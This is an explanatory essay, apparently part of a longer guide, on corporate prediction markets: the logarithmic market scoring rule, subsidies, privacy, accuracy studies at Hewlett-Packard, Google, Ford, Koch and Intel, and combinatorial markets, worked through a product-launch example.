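The sponsor's total payment is therefore the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first, however many people trade. The payments in between cancel out. In the launch market, the sponsor loses most if the final price of the winning security is 1, and that loss is 100 × ln(1/0.5) = 69.3. The tester's trade would earn 47.0 of this, and a later trader who was certain of a delay could earn at most the remaining 22.3. With *n* outcomes and equal starting prices, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln *n*, or 160.9 for five ranges. Unequal starting prices raise this limit. If the program opened "late" at 35%, the sponsor could lose up to 105.0.

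Someone who pushes the price the wrong way increases the reward for correcting it. Suppose the lead sells "late" down to 0.30 to make her project look good. If the tester is right that "late" has an 80% chance, this costs the lead 34.1 units on average. The tester can then buy from 0.30 up to 0.80, and her expected profit rises from 19.3 to 53.4. The sponsor pays the same as before, because the extra 34.1 comes from the lead.

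The sponsor chooses *b* before trading opens:

| *b* | Sponsor's greatest loss | Cost of moving "late" from 0.50 to 0.80 | Highest price a trader with 100 units can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 | above 0.99 |
| 100 | 69.3 | 91.6 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 916 | 0.55 |

If *b* is small, one careless employee can swing the forecast, but if it is large, it takes many people to move the forecast from the organizer's starting point. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the rule's main attraction as its ability to handle any number of traders. It works as a market maker with many traders and as an ordinary scoring rule with one.

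The market price can differ from the traders' average belief. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studies cautious traders with different beliefs who trade repeatedly with a market maker. If they have exponential utility, like the cautious lead in the section on scoring rules, the price settles at the geometric mean of their beliefs. With the LMSR, the opening price counts as one more belief, with a weight that grows with *b*. Suppose several traders would each refuse a 50-50 bet to win 100 units if they could lose more than 49. With *b* = 100 and an opening price of 0.50, one such trader who believes a delay is 80% likely stops buying at 0.67. Four traders with that belief bring the price to 0.75, so the director would still underestimate the risk of a delay.

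### Where the profits come from

In theory, employees who can trade only with each other may not trade at all. Suppose the tester offers a colleague 0.60 for "late". If he thinks about why she wants it, he may conclude that she knows something and that he would lose by selling. One side's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot both be right to expect a profit. Milgrom and Stokey proved in 1982 that no trade takes place if both are rational, started with the same view of the project and care only about winning. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, cites this no-trade theorem to explain why the market maker has to lose money on average. The tester's expected profit of 19.3 units comes from the sponsor, so it doesn't depend on a colleague making a mistake.

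Google's auction had no such subsidy, and people traded anyway. Hanson remarks that speculation in most betting markets seems irrational for most participants, but they still take part. People trade because they disagree, overrate their own judgement and enjoy the game. Google also ran markets on fun topics to attract traders to the serious ones. A firm can probably do without a subsidy for popular questions, but a subsidy is safer for a dull question that few people understand.

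### What traders can win

An LMSR market that uses play money pays its subsidy in play money as well, so the subsidy is worth only what traders can get for it. The three firms handled this differently:

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | $10,000 a quarter in a raffle, or $25–100 per active trader | Several $100 gift certificates, by lottery | None |
| How winnings counted | Tickets in proportion to currency held | Chances in proportion to currency held | Publicity for the best traders |

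Ford could not offer prizes to staff outside the United States for legal and regulatory reasons. Google also published rankings of its best traders.

A raffle can give a prize to someone who traded badly, but a prize only for the best trader would reward gambling. Suppose 100 people start with 100 units each, and one security costs 0.05 and has a true 3% chance of paying out 1 unit. Someone who spends everything on it has a 3% chance of ending up with 2,000 units and a 97% chance of ending up with nothing. That averages 60 units, so the bet is a bad idea under a raffle. If the only prize goes to whoever finishes with the most units, the same bet offers up to a 3% chance of winning, compared with 1% for an average trader. People would buy unlikely outcomes and push their prices too high. Rankings can have the same effect if colleagues notice who came first but not who came last. Cowgill and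 Zitzewitz expected this problem to be worst at Koch, where rankings were the only reward.

Awarding raffle tickets in proportion to winnings avoids the problem. It should also make cautious people less cautious, for the same reason that paying a forecaster in lottery chances does. But if the prize budget is fixed, the difficulty behind the no-trade theorem returns. If the tester wins 47 units, her share of the tickets grows and everyone else's shrinks, so in dollars the traders can again gain only at each other's expense. A sponsor who wants the subsidy to increase the traders' total dollar winnings could instead promise a fixed sum for each unit of currency.

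Such prizes are also much too small to offset the lead's outside stake, so the market depends on people who have none.

### When prices gather what traders know

Even honest, well-paid traders may leave the price uninformative. Suppose the product will ship on time if, and only if, the supplier's part matches the software. The engineer knows whether the old part or the new one is coming, and the tester knows which of the two the software works with. Everyone starts out thinking all four combinations are equally likely. Whatever each of them has learned, the engineer and the tester both put the chance of a match at 50%. The price stays at 0.50, although the two of them together know whether the product will ship on time.

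Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, give the same example with an election and show that a second security can solve the problem. If employees can also trade on which part is coming, the engineer will move the price of that security towards 0 or 1. The tester sees the price and can then work out whether the launch will be late.

Ostrovsky showed that the general condition is separability. A security is separable unless, for some starting beliefs, all the traders agree on its value whatever each of them privately knows, yet their combined knowledge would show that value to be wrong. He proved that the price of a separable security always ends up where it would be if the traders had pooled everything they knew. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no trader could do better by changing plans, even if some traders hold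 back at first to profit later. For a non-separable security, there are starting beliefs and an equilibrium in which the price never reaches that level.

He considers an outsider who sees only the trades and whose beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the outsider was still unsure of the answer, separability means that some trader could use her information to make a profit that didn't shrink over time. No trader would pass up that profit in equilibrium, so the outsider's beliefs cannot settle this way. The proof assumes a fixed group of traders who are indifferent to risk, share the same starting beliefs and can trade any number of times.

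Many launch questions meet the condition. The security is separable if the supplier and the software faults each add some days of delay and the product is on time when the total is small enough. It is also separable if each person knows whether one component is ready and the launch needs them all. The condition can fail when the meaning of one person's information depends on somebody else's, as with the part and the software.

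The organizer often doesn't know what each trader knows. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) shows that very few securities are separable whatever the traders know, and that those few reveal little. Most others become reliable if they pay a different amount in every possible situation and traders can get information cheaply enough. A yes/no security pays only two amounts, so if there are at least two ways to ship on time and two ways to be late, it may fail for some starting beliefs however cheap the information is, as long as it isn't free. A security that pays according to the shipping date comes closer to paying a different amount in every situation, so the organizer may do better to ask when the product will ship than whether it will make the deadline.

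Adding securities helps, but covering every case takes too many. Suppose the outcome depends on ten yes/no facts, which makes 1,024 possible situations, and the product is on time in half of them. A formula from Chen and colleagues gives a minimum of 511 securities for a market that always reveals the traders' combined estimate of the launch. An organizer who knows exactly who knows what could use a single security, but its payout would be a long number whose digits stand for different people's information, and few employees would want to trade it.

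Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found, in theory and in a laboratory experiment, that prices of separable securities can also fail to combine traders' information when some traders cannot put precise probabilities on events and dislike that uncertainty. The organizer's opening price then affects the final price.

### Hiding who traded

The tester may worry about what the lead will think of her if she bets on a delay. Cummings, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, suggest that such fears could make prices too optimistic, because people with bad news stay out of the market.

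Removing names from trades only partly protects traders. Whoever runs the market can usually still see the names. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) matched Google's trades to where people sat and found that close neighbors traded alike. Rankings can also identify traders, since a tester who jumps to the top just after a launch slips has evidently bet on a delay. Price changes reveal trades too. Under the LMSR, anyone who sees the price of "late" go from 0.50 to 0.80 can calculate that somebody bought 138.6 securities, and may remember who had just come out of a meeting about faults.

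Cummings and colleagues therefore want not only names hidden, but everything other people can observe to be almost as likely whether or not the tester reported a probable delay. Under differential privacy, the standard measure, her report can change the probability of any observation by a factor of at most e^ε. The smaller ε is, the easier it is for her to deny having made the report. At ε = 1, the limit is a factor of about 2.7.

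Such protection is affordable if everyone bets once. In one such scheme, each person submits a probability and a stake, and the organizer pays them according to how their score compares with a randomly blurred average of everyone's scores. Reporting their true probability remains each person's best choice. At ε = 1, expected winnings and losses shrink to 63% of what they would otherwise be. The organizer can break even only on average, because if the books balanced exactly, the tester's colleagues could add up their own results and deduce hers. The scheme hides people's forecasts but not their stakes.

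Protection is much harder to provide in a market with continuous trading. The program could add random purchases to disguise real ones, but these push the price away from what informed traders think is right, and those traders profit by pushing it back. Suppose the right price for "late" is 0.80, *b* is 100, and the random purchases keep pushing the price down to 0.70. Each correction earns traders 2.6 units on average, so 100 corrections would cost the sponsor about 257, nearly four times the usual limit of 69.3. To stop the losses, the program has to reduce the random purchases until real trades are visible again. Cummings and colleagues proved that if the sponsor's losses are limited, e^ε must grow faster than linearly with the number of trades, so the protection soon becomes useless. The proof covers a general class of market makers that includes the LMSR.

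They suggested a trading fee as a possible solution, and Frongillo and Waggoner (2017), in *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets*, showed how it could work. In their design, each person can buy or sell at most one security at a time and pays a small fee before seeing the random purchase that follows. The fee cancels the expected profit from betting against the noise, but people whose beliefs are far enough from the price can still gain by trading. The market grows in stages, each with room for four times as many trades as the last, and the fees from one completed stage cover the possible loss in the next. The sponsor's loss is therefore limited however many people trade.

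The design suits large markets better than the launch market. Suppose the firm wants ε = 1, room for 1,000 trades, and a published price within five points of the undisguised one 95% of the time. Frongillo and Waggoner's single-stage formula then gives a *b* of about 3,000. The sponsor could lose up to about 2,100 units, and 1,000 purchases of "late" would move the undisguised price only from 0.50 to about 0.58. The formula is conservative, so a smaller *b* might be enough. But a firm with a few dozen informed employees would probably protect them better by collecting sealed forecasts at set dates.

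## How accurate internal prediction markets have been

A firm already has project plans and sales forecasts, so it needs to know whether market prices are more accurate. Researchers judge prices partly by calibration. In a well-calibrated market, events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. If Google's teams met exactly 65% of their objectives, as the company advised, a market that priced every objective at 65% would be perfectly calibrated, but a director couldn't use it to find out whether his own launch was more likely to slip than any other. Researchers therefore also use mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. This error is lower when prices distinguish the launches that will slip from the ones that won't.

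The earliest company study that Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite is Gerhard Ortner's 1998 report on Siemens, where employees traded on project deadlines. Most later trials with published results were about sales, for which a firm usually has an official forecast to compare with the market price.

### Sales forecasts at Hewlett-Packard

*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes twelve markets run at Hewlett-Packard between 1996 and 1999. One was about the staff's profit-sharing bonus and the rest were about product sales, mostly three months ahead. Each market offered a security for each of eight to ten ranges of possible results, and the security for the range that contained the actual result paid $1. Between 7 and 26 people traded in each market, mainly from marketing and finance. To keep trade going, the researchers added about five people from the company's laboratories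 who knew little about the products. Each market ran for a week and opened only at lunchtime and outside office hours, because managers didn't want trading to distract people from work.

To get a single sales figure, Chen and Plott averaged the last half of the trades in each range, treated these averages as probabilities and worked out the expected sales. Hewlett-Packard had an official forecast in eight cases:

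| Product and date of trading | Traders | Error of official forecast | Error of market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, November 1996 | 26 | 13.2% | 4.6% |
| B, January 1997 | 20 | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| C, May 1997 | 21 | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| D, May 1997 | 21 | 32.1% | 31.6% |
| B, May 1997 | 21 | 29.7% | 24.5% |
| C, June 1997 | 24 | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| D, June 1997 | 24 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| E, June 1997 | 24 | 28.3% | 24.9% |
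| Average | | 22.0% | 19.8% |

The market's forecast was closer than the official one six times out of eight, but rarely by much. Half of the total improvement came from product A, which the traders were forecasting only one month ahead. The two forecasts missed in the same direction seven times out of eight, so the traders seem to have shared most of the planners' mistakes. Some of the similarity may have arisen because the planners consulted the market, which Chen and Plott heard they had done more than once when preparing the official forecast. If so, the comparison understates what the market added.

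Hewlett-Packard also used its official forecast to set sales quotas and pay, which gave managers the reasons to slant it that Jensen describes. Hahn and Tetlock say the company's markets beat official forecasts of printer sales 15 times out of 16, a much more favorable count than in Chen and Plott's own paper.

The market was better at predicting whether the official forecast was too high or too low. For each of the eight cases, Chen and Plott checked whether the prices gave a higher probability to sales above the official figure or below it. Sales fell on the more probable side every time. The chance of guessing all eight correctly by flipping a coin is 1 in 256, but the cases came from only four months of trading and were probably not independent.

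Across all twelve markets, the outcomes were consistent with the probabilities the prices implied, but twelve outcomes are too few to detect anything except gross miscalibration. The last three markets had no official forecast for comparison and only twelve, twelve and seven traders. Their errors were 49%, 53% and 10%.

### Three companies and their experts

Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study of Google, Ford and Koch Industries is much larger. The 2013 draft gives these totals:

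| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Main subjects | Company objectives, outside news, fun | Weekly car sales, new car features | Economic figures, prices, politics |

Although the rewards for good trading were small, market prices had lower errors than the available expert forecasts at all three firms:

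| Questions | Expert forecast | Number compared | Market's mean squared error, as a share of the expert's | Probability of so large a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly sales of six models | Official company forecast | 78 forecasts | 74.2% | 10.4% |
| Google, demand for products | Ranges drawn up by an expert | 52 markets | 72.7% | under 0.01% |
| Koch, economic figures in ranges | Ranges drawn up by an expert | 185 markets | 92.4% | 0.2% |
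| Koch, economic figures over or under a threshold | An expert's middle estimate | 296 markets | 90.8% | 0.2% |

Squaring the errors makes the gains look bigger than they are. When mean squared error falls by a quarter, the typical error falls by about 14%. At Koch the typical error was only 4 to 5% smaller. On over-or-under questions, if the expert is treated as giving each side a 50% chance, the expert's mean squared error is 0.25. A market that always gave its favoured side a 65% chance, and was right 65% of the time, would improve on that by about as much as Koch's did.

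The most convincing test comes from Ford, which has long forecast its sales and needs the forecasts to plan parts and production. Cowgill and Zitzewitz took the market price from just before the expert issued the official forecast, 11 days ahead of the week being forecast, and very few traders could see the official figures. But the test covered only thirteen weeks, and the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The published 2015 article, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), repeats the 25% improvement and the same p-value. The combination of the two forecasts that best matched actual sales gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the expert 0.38, so Ford would have done better to use both than either alone.

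The other comparisons are weaker, because Google and Koch had no formal forecasts of the things their employees traded on. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had to infer an expert's forecast from the ranges or threshold the expert chose for each market, and the expert may have spent little time choosing them. Traders could also see the ranges before their first trade, so they only had to improve on the expert's opinion. The researchers used prices from the first day of trading, so the two forecasts date from about the same time, but the traders still had this advantage.

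A more serious gap for the launch question is that the Google comparison covers only demand. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had no manager's forecast to compare with the market prices on deadlines, so their results don't show whether a market would have been more accurate than a candid project lead.

The sample may also make markets look more accurate than they are. *Corporate prediction markets work well, given time* (2015), a post on an economics blog, points out that researchers see only the markets that lasted and whose owners agreed to share data. Survival can't explain everything, since Google and Ford had closed their markets by 2015 despite the markets' record. But the 2013 draft lists more than thirty other organizations that had run such markets and cites studies of only four of them.

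### Optimism about deadlines

Google's prices looked roughly calibrated when Cowgill and Zitzewitz pooled all the securities. Those priced under 0.20 were slightly underpriced, and the others slightly overpriced. But pooling can hide a large error. Suppose "on time" trades at 0.50 for every launch, and only 20% of launches are on time. "Late" also trades at 0.50 and pays out 80% of the time. Exactly half of all the securities priced at 0.50 pay out, so the pooled prices look calibrated.

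The researchers therefore recorded which outcomes were good for the company and measured how overpriced the best one was, after allowing for a general tendency to overprice favourites:

| Subject at Google | Markets | How far the price of the best outcome was too high |
|---|---|---|
| Completing projects on schedule | 38 | 24 points |
| Product quality | 22 | 9 points (not significant) |
| Demand for products | 51 | 4 points (not significant) |
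| Outside news | 42 | 11 points too low |

According to the earlier paper by Cowgill and colleagues, in Google's markets with two outcomes, the outcome that was better for the company traded at 46% on average, and buyers lost an average of 26 points on it. It therefore came true only about 20% of the time. These averages count every trade, so markets with more trades weigh more. In the launch example, the director would see a nearly even chance of shipping on time when the true chance was the 20% that the lead privately estimated.

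Public forecasting sites show a similar mix of good overall calibration and bias in some areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions on four platforms, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low. A firm deciding whether to trust its launch market should therefore check its markets' record on launches, not their overall record.

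The optimism in Google's markets could come from people who stood to gain from it. Members of a project's team and their friends made a disproportionate share of the optimistic trades about that project, though the evidence is statistically clear only for the friends. Both groups earned slightly less than other traders, but the difference could be due to chance. They made only a tenth of the trades, so other people must also have been willing to buy at the optimistic prices.

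Some of these other people were new to the company, and the more recently someone had joined, the more optimistically they traded. Most new employees came straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may have mistaken official deadlines for forecasts, when Google meant them as goals. Mood also seems to have affected trading. When Google's share price rose 2%, prediction market prices were 3 to 4 points higher for outcomes that were good for the company. The effect was gone two days later, so it probably didn't reflect real news about the projects. Employees who were trying to impress a director would have had no reason to trade more optimistically when the share price rose.

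Better-informed colleagues traded in the other direction. Software engineers earned about nine points more per security than other employees, and staff at the Mountain View headquarters were less optimistic than people elsewhere. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that these traders pushed prices back towards accurate levels. The correction must have been incomplete for most of the period, because securities on finishing on schedule were still priced 24 points too high on average.

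Prices also didn't become more accurate as a market received more trades. The first five trades showed almost no optimism, while trades 101 to 200 overpriced the best outcome by 16 points. Only 46 of the 157 markets had more than 100 trades, and these may have been about the projects that employees cared about most.

Experience across many markets did help. The best outcome was overpriced by about 21 points at the start of the two and a half years, but this bias had disappeared by the end. Experienced traders sold more and bet against overpriced favourites. Only about a third of traders returned from one quarter to the next, but those who had traded well were more likely to return, and they kept trading well. Cowgill and Zitzewitz doubt that employees' reasons for flattering their own projects vanished between 2005 and 2007, so they think learning explains much of the change. This is good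 news for a firm that intends to run markets for years, but if a firm opens its first market on a single important launch, beginners will set the prices.

Google's traders also preferred buying to selling, which made the average security 1.7 points too expensive. Hewlett-Packard's traders may have had the same preference, since the prices of the ranges added up to more than $1 in all twelve markets, although only one range could pay out. If the organizer of a yes/no market issues only a security for an on-time launch, a preference for buying could by itself raise that security's price. Issuing a "late" security as well lets pessimists buy too.

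Koch's prices showed almost no bias and were well calibrated from the beginning. The few exceptions, such as overestimates of inflation and unemployment, were only slightly more numerous than chance would produce. Koch's questions were about subjects such as housing figures and oil prices, which traders couldn't influence and which didn't reflect on their work. This fits the idea that optimism comes from having a stake in the answer. But Koch also handpicked its 57 traders for their expertise, so the choice of subjects may not fully explain the lack of bias.

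### Ford's car features

Ford's markets in new car features were the least accurate of those that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied. All 48 securities, each a bet that a feature would attract enough interest in a focus group, opened at 0.50. The average trade was 11 points above the security's eventual value, and securities trading below 0.70 were substantially overpriced. When employees disagreed about a feature, its price stayed in the middle of the scale, but apparently none of these features attracted enough interest.

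The opening price set by Ford's automated market maker can't be the main cause, because the researchers found much the same pattern when they looked only at trades after the 25th, the 50th or the 100th in each security, and only at securities that many people had both bought and sold. Perhaps people who design and market cars like new features more than their customers do. Ford's sales markets, which had some of the same traders, were close to calibrated.

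The features market still put the features in a useful order. On average, a feature priced 10 points higher than another succeeded about 17 points more often. Ford could therefore have used the prices to drop the least promising ideas, but not to estimate how likely any one idea was to succeed. In 2011 it announced that it had decided against a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner based on the trading.

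It is impossible to say whether these prices would have improved with practice, as Google's did, because after about two weeks Ford switched from paying traders according to the focus groups to paying them according to the final market price. Under that rule, traders have to guess what other traders will think. If everyone expects the vacuum cleaner to finish at 0.80, everyone gains by buying it at 0.70, whatever customers want. The draft of the Cowgill and Zitzewitz article named both Google and Ford as having an optimism bias, but the abstract published in 2015 mentions the bias only at Google.

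### Intel's shared prize

A firm can also let people bet without trading with each other. Intel did this for its sales forecasts, using a system modelled on pari-mutuel betting, in which racecourses divide the money staked among those who backed the winner. Each participant spreads a budget over ranges of possible sales. Once actual sales are known, those who bet on the correct range share a prize in proportion to their stakes. The fraction of all the money staked on a range is used as the probability that sales will fall within it.

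Suppose there are only two ranges, the others have put 60 units on "high sales" and 40 on "low sales", and the prize is $100. An employee with 10 units left would own 10/70, or 14%, of the winning stakes if she correctly chose "high", and 10/50, or 20%, if she correctly chose "low". If she thinks the chance of high sales is 65%, she expects $9.29 from "high" and $7.00 from "low", so she picks "high". If she thinks it is 55%, she expects $7.86 from "high" and $9.00 from "low", so she picks "low". Stakes therefore move towards what people believe. She may prefer to wait until she has seen everyone else's stakes, but organizers can discourage this by raising the price of a stake over time.

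Gillen, Plott and Shum (2017), in *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation*, report that the system's forecasts at Intel were very accurate and often beat the company's own, particularly over short periods and for products Intel sold directly to customers. In the 2014 working paper, the system beat the official forecast in 59% of cases. Cowgill and Zitzewitz say the trial covered 46 combinations of product and period. If the 59% rests on about that many comparisons, the system would do at least this well by luck alone roughly one time in seven.

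Intel's own account is more favorable but less detailed. In 2007 Jay Hopman of Intel wrote that the market's forecasts were at least as accurate as the official ones, with up to 20% less error. In the longest series, six of eight fell within 2.7% of actual sales. The official forecasts were typically off by only a few percent, so a 20% improvement might mean an error of 2.4% instead of 3%. Hopman noted that the two sets of forecasts were not independent. In a comment on Midas Oracle's *Intel Business Case*, which reprints parts of Hopman's article, Robin Hanson asked how many markets Intel had run and whether the official forecasters could see the market's figures or the market's traders could see the official ones. Without those answers, readers can't tell how much of the accuracy came from the market.

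Hopman credited the results partly to anonymity, which was meant to free people from their managers' expectations. But he also said that everyone knew who had taken part and who had won, although Intel never published the names.

### Markets or individual forecasts

A firm could get many of the benefits of an internal prediction market by asking several employees for their probabilities and combining them. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues compared markets with polls and simple statistical models for thousands of sporting events and films, and found the markets' advantage surprisingly small. For professional football, according to Goel, the Las Vegas betting market was 3% more accurate than an elementary model and 1% more accurate than a simple poll. But fans all see the same matches, so a market has little scattered information to collect. A market might help more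 in a firm where an engineer knows about the supplier and a tester knows about the faults.

Chen, Fine and Huberman (2001), in *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups*, tested that situation in Hewlett-Packard's laboratory, in five sessions with eight to 13 Stanford students each. In every round they secretly picked one of ten letters and filled an urn with three balls for that letter and one for each of the other nine. Each student privately saw a few balls, three on average, drawn one at a time and put back. Seeing the same letter twice was a useful hint, and together the students had enough hints to come close to the answer.

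The students first traded securities on the ten letters, in six rounds of 90 seconds. Then, with new letters and new draws, they reported probabilities individually by dividing 100 tickets among the letters. A logarithmic scoring rule set their pay. The researchers combined the reports by multiplying everyone's probabilities for each letter and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This calculation is correct when each person has separate information and everyone began with no reason to favour any letter.

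They also tried a weighted version to correct for the tendency of cautious people to report something too close to an even spread. The formula raises each person's probability to a power *βᵢ* before multiplying:

*P*(*s*) = *p*₁(*s*)^*β*₁ · *p*₂(*s*)^*β*₂ · … / (the same product summed over all outcomes).

If a tester believes the chance of shipping on time is 20% but cautiously reports 30%, a power of 1.64 corrects the report to 20%. The researchers estimated each student's power from the trading stage. They divided the value of the student's holdings by a measure of how risky the holdings were, then adjusted for the whole group's attitude to risk. They inferred that attitude from the sum of the prices, since traders who pay more in total than the winning security can return must enjoy the gamble.

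The researchers scored every method by its distance from the forecast of someone who had seen all the balls. Zero is perfect on this scale. Averaged over the five sessions, the results were:

| Method | Distance from the ideal forecast |
|---|---|
| Giving every letter the same probability | 1.69 |
| Market prices | 1.18 |
| Best individual forecaster | 1.02 |
| Individual reports multiplied together | 0.51 |
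| Individual reports with weights | 0.40 |

In four of the five sessions, the best single forecaster beat the market. Nearly all of the gain came from collecting scored reports and multiplying them. The weights helped mostly in the first session, which had only seven reporting rounds. Over the other four sessions, the plain and weighted versions both averaged 0.36. A firm could therefore probably skip the trading stage.

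This experiment is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, but its conditions put the market at a disadvantage. About ten students had nine minutes to trade ten securities without an automated market maker, while Google's employees had up to three months. The students also had no outside stake, so the experiment doesn't show which method works better when a project lead wants to look on track.

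The multiplication rule also works better for the urn than for an office, where people may share evidence. Suppose that past launches have succeeded half the time, and that the engineer and the tester each put the chance of this one at 20%. If they have separate evidence, the rule correctly gives a combined forecast of 6%. But if both are relying on the same news of a supplier delay, the right forecast is still 20%, and the rule is wrong because it counts that news twice. Google's employees traded like the people sitting near them, which suggests that shared evidence is common. A simple average would give 20% in both cases, which is right if they share their evidence and far too high if they don't.

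## Markets in combinations of events

The markets and pooled forecasts described so far give the director a single probability for the launch. He often wants to know something more specific, such as the chance that the product will ship on time if the supplier delivers a new part. If that chance is 80%, he can book the advertising as soon as the part arrives. If it is 40%, the part's arrival shouldn't reassure him much.

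He can't work this out from separate markets on the launch and the supplier. If both trade at 0.50, the launch could depend entirely on the supplier, have nothing to do with the supplier, or be on time only if the supplier fails. The chance of shipping on time if the part arrives could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%.

Separate markets also give people no way to trade on conditional knowledge. The tester may know how the new part would affect the schedule without knowing whether it will arrive. Polk, Hanson and colleagues designed a market on the Middle East for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with such traders in mind. Their example in *The Policy Analysis Market* is an expert on Jordan who can judge how the length of Iraqi resistance would affect the monarchy but has no special knowledge of American military policy.

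Prices in separate markets can contradict each other. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) point out in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that a racetrack bet on a horse to win doesn't directly change its odds of finishing in the first two, although it should. If "ships by June" traded at 0.50 and "ships by July" at 0.45, someone could sell the first, buy the second and profit without risk. Until a trader notices this, the director sees two prices that can't both be right. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) analyses such opportunities for risk-free profit in pairs of linked markets, such as one on who will win a state election and another on the winning margin.

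### One market for every combination

In a combinatorial market, people can trade on combinations of events and on the chance of one event if another happens. Hanson's version uses a single LMSR, the market maker's formula described earlier, with a security for every possible combination.

Two yes-or-no events make four combinations, or states. Suppose each starts at 25%, and *b*, which sets the scale of payments, is 100. The tester believes that if the supplier delivers, the product has an 80% chance of shipping on time. The market puts this at 50%, because the two states in which the supplier delivers are equally likely. She changes it to 80%, and the program shifts probability from one of those states to the other:

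| State | Probability before | Probability after | Tester's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier delivers, product on time | 25% | 40% | +47.0 |
| Supplier delivers, product late | 25% | 10% | −91.6 |
| Supplier fails, product on time | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Supplier fails, product late | 25% | 25% | 0 |

As in the simple launch market, her net gain or loss in each state is 100 × ln(new probability / old probability). She pays 91.6 units. She collects 138.6 if the supplier delivers and the product is on time, and nothing if the supplier delivers and the product is late. If the supplier fails, the program returns her stake. The overall chance of an on-time launch rises from 50% to 65%, while the supplier's chance of delivering stays at 50%.

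If she is right, the trade earns her an average of 19.3 units when the supplier delivers and nothing when it doesn't, so it is worth 9.6 to her in advance. If the supplier had only a 5% chance of delivering, the same trade would be worth about 1. Traders therefore have little reason to study unlikely conditions, even though the director may most want to ask about an unlikely disaster.

Combinatorial markets also help in the earlier case, where the engineer knows which part is coming, the tester knows which part the software works with, and a simple market's price stays at 0.50. The tester can set the chance of an on-time launch at 95% if the new part comes and 5% if the old one does, which leaves the overall chance at 50%. When the engineer then raises the chance of the new part from 50% to 95%, the chance of an on-time launch rises to just over 90%, without either of them having to guess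 what the other knows.

### Leaving other forecasts alone

The tester's trade didn't move the supplier's price, which is what the director would want, since the tester has no information about the supplier. Hanson proved that under the LMSR, a bet on one event given another never changes the probability of the given event.

Any trade is a series of tiny steps, and each step changes the probability *pᵢ* of a state by

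*pᵢ* · (*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)/*b*,

where *yᵢ* is what the step adds to the trader's winnings in that state, and *ȳ* is the average of these amounts over all states, weighted by their current probabilities. A tiny trade at the quoted price is a fair bet, so *ȳ* is zero. In the states where the supplier fails, the tester has nothing at stake and *yᵢ* is zero as well, so their probabilities stay put. The probability that the supplier delivers is whatever remains, so that can't change either.

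Other proper scoring rules don't have this property. If the firm built the same market on the quadratic rule, a conditional bet that raised the estimated chance of launch from 50% to 80% would also lower the estimated chance that the supplier delivers from 50% to 46%. The director would see the supplier's price drop, though nobody had learned anything about the supplier. Hanson showed that the logarithmic rule is the only one that avoids this side effect when there are at least three states.

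He calls this property modularity, because people who specialize in different events can each update their own part of the forecast without changing the rest. Suppose the market also covers whether the product will meet its sales target. Traders have put the chance at 70% if the product ships on time and 30% if it is late, whatever the supplier does. When the tester's trade raises the chance of shipping on time to 65%, the overall chance of meeting the target rises from 50% to 0.65 × 70% + 0.35 × 30%, or 56%. The 70% and 30% don't change, because the tester expressed no opinion about sales. In separate markets, her news would affect the sales forecast only if someone in the sales market heard it and traded on it.

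### The cost in money and in computing

With *n* yes-or-no events there are 2ⁿ states. If they all start out equally likely, the sponsor can lose at most *b* · ln(2ⁿ), which is *b* · *n* · ln 2:

| Events | States | Sponsor's greatest loss when *b* is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 139 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 693 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,386 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 3,466 |

This is the same as the greatest loss on *n* separate markets with the same *b*, so allowing bets on combinations does not increase the subsidy. Prices are harder to compute, however. To quote one price, the program has to add up a term for every state in which the security pays, then divide by the sum of the terms for all states. Doing this one state at a time is quick for ten events but infeasible for fifty.

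Chen and colleagues showed that a cleverer program can't avoid the problem in general. They proved that a program that could always quote LMSR prices quickly could also solve counting problems that seem to have no fast solution. Suppose there are three events: the supplier delivers, a backup part passes its tests, and the software team finishes a workaround. These give eight possible states, so a trader buys 100 × ln 8 = 207.9 securities of each of two kinds. One kind pays if the supplier delivers or the backup passes, and the other pays if the backup passes or the workaround is finished. In the market maker's formula, a state in which both kinds pay counts for 8 × 8 = 64, a state in which one pays counts for 8, and a state in which neither pays counts for 1, for a total of 337. The program charges the trader 100 × ln(337/8), or 374.1 units, and anyone can calculate the 337 from that charge.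 Dividing 337 by 64 and rounding down gives 5, the number of states that satisfy both conditions.

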